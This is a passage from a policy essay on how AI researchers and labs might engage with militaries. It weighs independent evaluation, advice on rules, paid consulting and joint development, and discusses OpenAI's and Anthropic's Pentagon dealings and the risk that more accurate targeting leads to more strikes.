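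Keeping military and civilian infrastructure separate could also protect civilian services from attack. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, which could apply to a data centre that serves both hospitals and an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that individual researchers could become targets too, but this is less convincing because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

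A frontier lab would find it hard to keep to the proposed boundary because its civilian and military products often come from the same model. But even a partial boundary could be useful. The lab could still disclose which staff do military work and let the others refuse it.

Contact can also lend a project credibility without changing it. OpenAI promised that its classified deployment would keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Those researchers provide real protection if they can stop a deployment, but even if they can only comment, the Pentagon and OpenAI can tell the public that safety experts were involved.

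Amodei made his charge of "safety theater" as a competitor in a bitter dispute, but The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts also doubted OpenAI's limits meant much without explicit exceptions in the contract. OpenAI answers that closeness makes its limits easier to enforce, which is a reasonable argument for having people inside. Outsiders would have more reason to believe that argument if they knew what those people could see and whether they could stop anything.

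### Better weapons and safer weapons

Some of the knowledge that makes a weapon safer also makes it more effective. Suppose an AI researcher helps halve a targeting system's error rate, from 10% of strikes to 5%. If commanders then trust the system enough to order 300 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 15, and those strikes may kill more people.

The 2024 paper applies similar reasoning to whole wars. The deaths of a country's own soldiers are politically damaging for its leaders, who may start more wars if they can send machines instead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this danger grows as the weapons improve, even if each war kills fewer civilians. They recommend that armies never deploy autonomous weapons without a meaningful human presence alongside them.

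Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They cite research showing that dominance in earlier military technologies didn't always bring stability, but nobody has measured how dominance in autonomous weapons affects it. Cheap drones can help a weaker country resist an invasion, as they have in Ukraine, so they might deter some wars. The researchers concede that if an aggressor built autonomous weapons that nothing else could stop, other countries might need their own. They also don't ask universities to refuse all military funding.

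People in defence reply that armies will look for targets anyway, and that a more reliable method harms fewer civilians. This is right if the number and type of strikes stay the same. In practice, whether fewer civilians are harmed depends on whether the army measures the harm and responds to it. Besides shrinking its test office, the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on assessing the risk to civilians, according to the Brennan Center report by Toh and Ayoub. A military that tests and assesses less is less likely to notice when greater accuracy leads to more strikes and more mistakes.

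A second reply is that if careful companies stay away, less careful ones will do the work. Anthropic's exclusion is a partial test of this claim. It didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI, and TechSpot reports that it sped up the search for other suppliers.

It is harder to say whether the new suppliers are less careful. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) described OpenAI's red lines as similar to Anthropic's, and several of the companies in the May agreements said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But those agreements allow any "lawful operational use", and Google and xAI had reportedly removed some restrictions from their models. Anthropic is also an imperfect test of what happens when a company abstains, because it wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own conditions.

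The argument about less careful suppliers could also justify almost any contract, since nearly every company can point to a worse competitor. It concerns selling to the military, and a researcher can evaluate a system without selling anything.

### Four kinds of contact

Independent evaluation has the widest support. Khlaaf wants it to replace the labs' judgements of their own products. Fujimoto and Benz want several parties to verify military AI together instead of each checking its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that a standing international forum set common test standards, though each government would do its own testing to protect its secrets.

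Some people who have worked in the labs agree. In March, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, argued that nobody's safety should depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*). Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI employee, described the layers of secrecy around military AI as "black boxes all the way down".

This agreement leaves open who counts as independent. A government tester is independent of the lab but not of the army that wants the system, while a university researcher may be independent of both but lack a security clearance. The effectiveness objection also applies in part to evaluators, because the army may use their findings to build a better weapon. But an evaluator can also conclude that a system isn't fit for use, and she doesn't profit if the army buys it.

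Both sides should also be able to accept advice on rules, provided the advisers don't make the final decision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) recommend banning AI from nuclear launch decisions and from giving orders to soldiers. People can support those rules without wanting labs to work for the Pentagon. A lab employee who advises on a rule that would bind her employer has a conflict of interest, but she can disclose it, and officials can compare her advice with a university researcher's. Former lab employees, such as Khlaaf, who worked at OpenAI, can also advise.

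The position papers contain little about paid advice to a lab, although it may be the most direct way for a humanitarian lawyer or a wargaming scholar to influence a model. The legitimacy objection also applies most strongly to paid advice, because the lab chooses the questions, may keep the answers confidential, and can mention the adviser's name whether or not it followed the advice.

The 2024 paper suggests that universities should oversee military grants as carefully as they oversee grants from industry. Universities could apply similar rules to consulting for labs. An adviser could disclose the payment and insist on the right to publish her general conclusions. If the lab also published what it did in response, readers could judge whether the advice made any difference. Classification would limit what they could publish about some work, but a lab need not keep tests of its public model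 secret.

Defence officials and some researchers disagree about joint development. The officials want engineers close to the people who use military AI systems, so that they can find and fix faults quickly. Khlaaf and colleagues want to keep commercial models out of such systems, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to keep civilian and military staff apart, though they accept that some collaboration is inevitable. An embedded engineer who noticed that the officer's ranking tool was flagging aid workers might correct it within days. But she would work for the company that sells the tool, and secrecy rules could prevent her from warning anyone outside.
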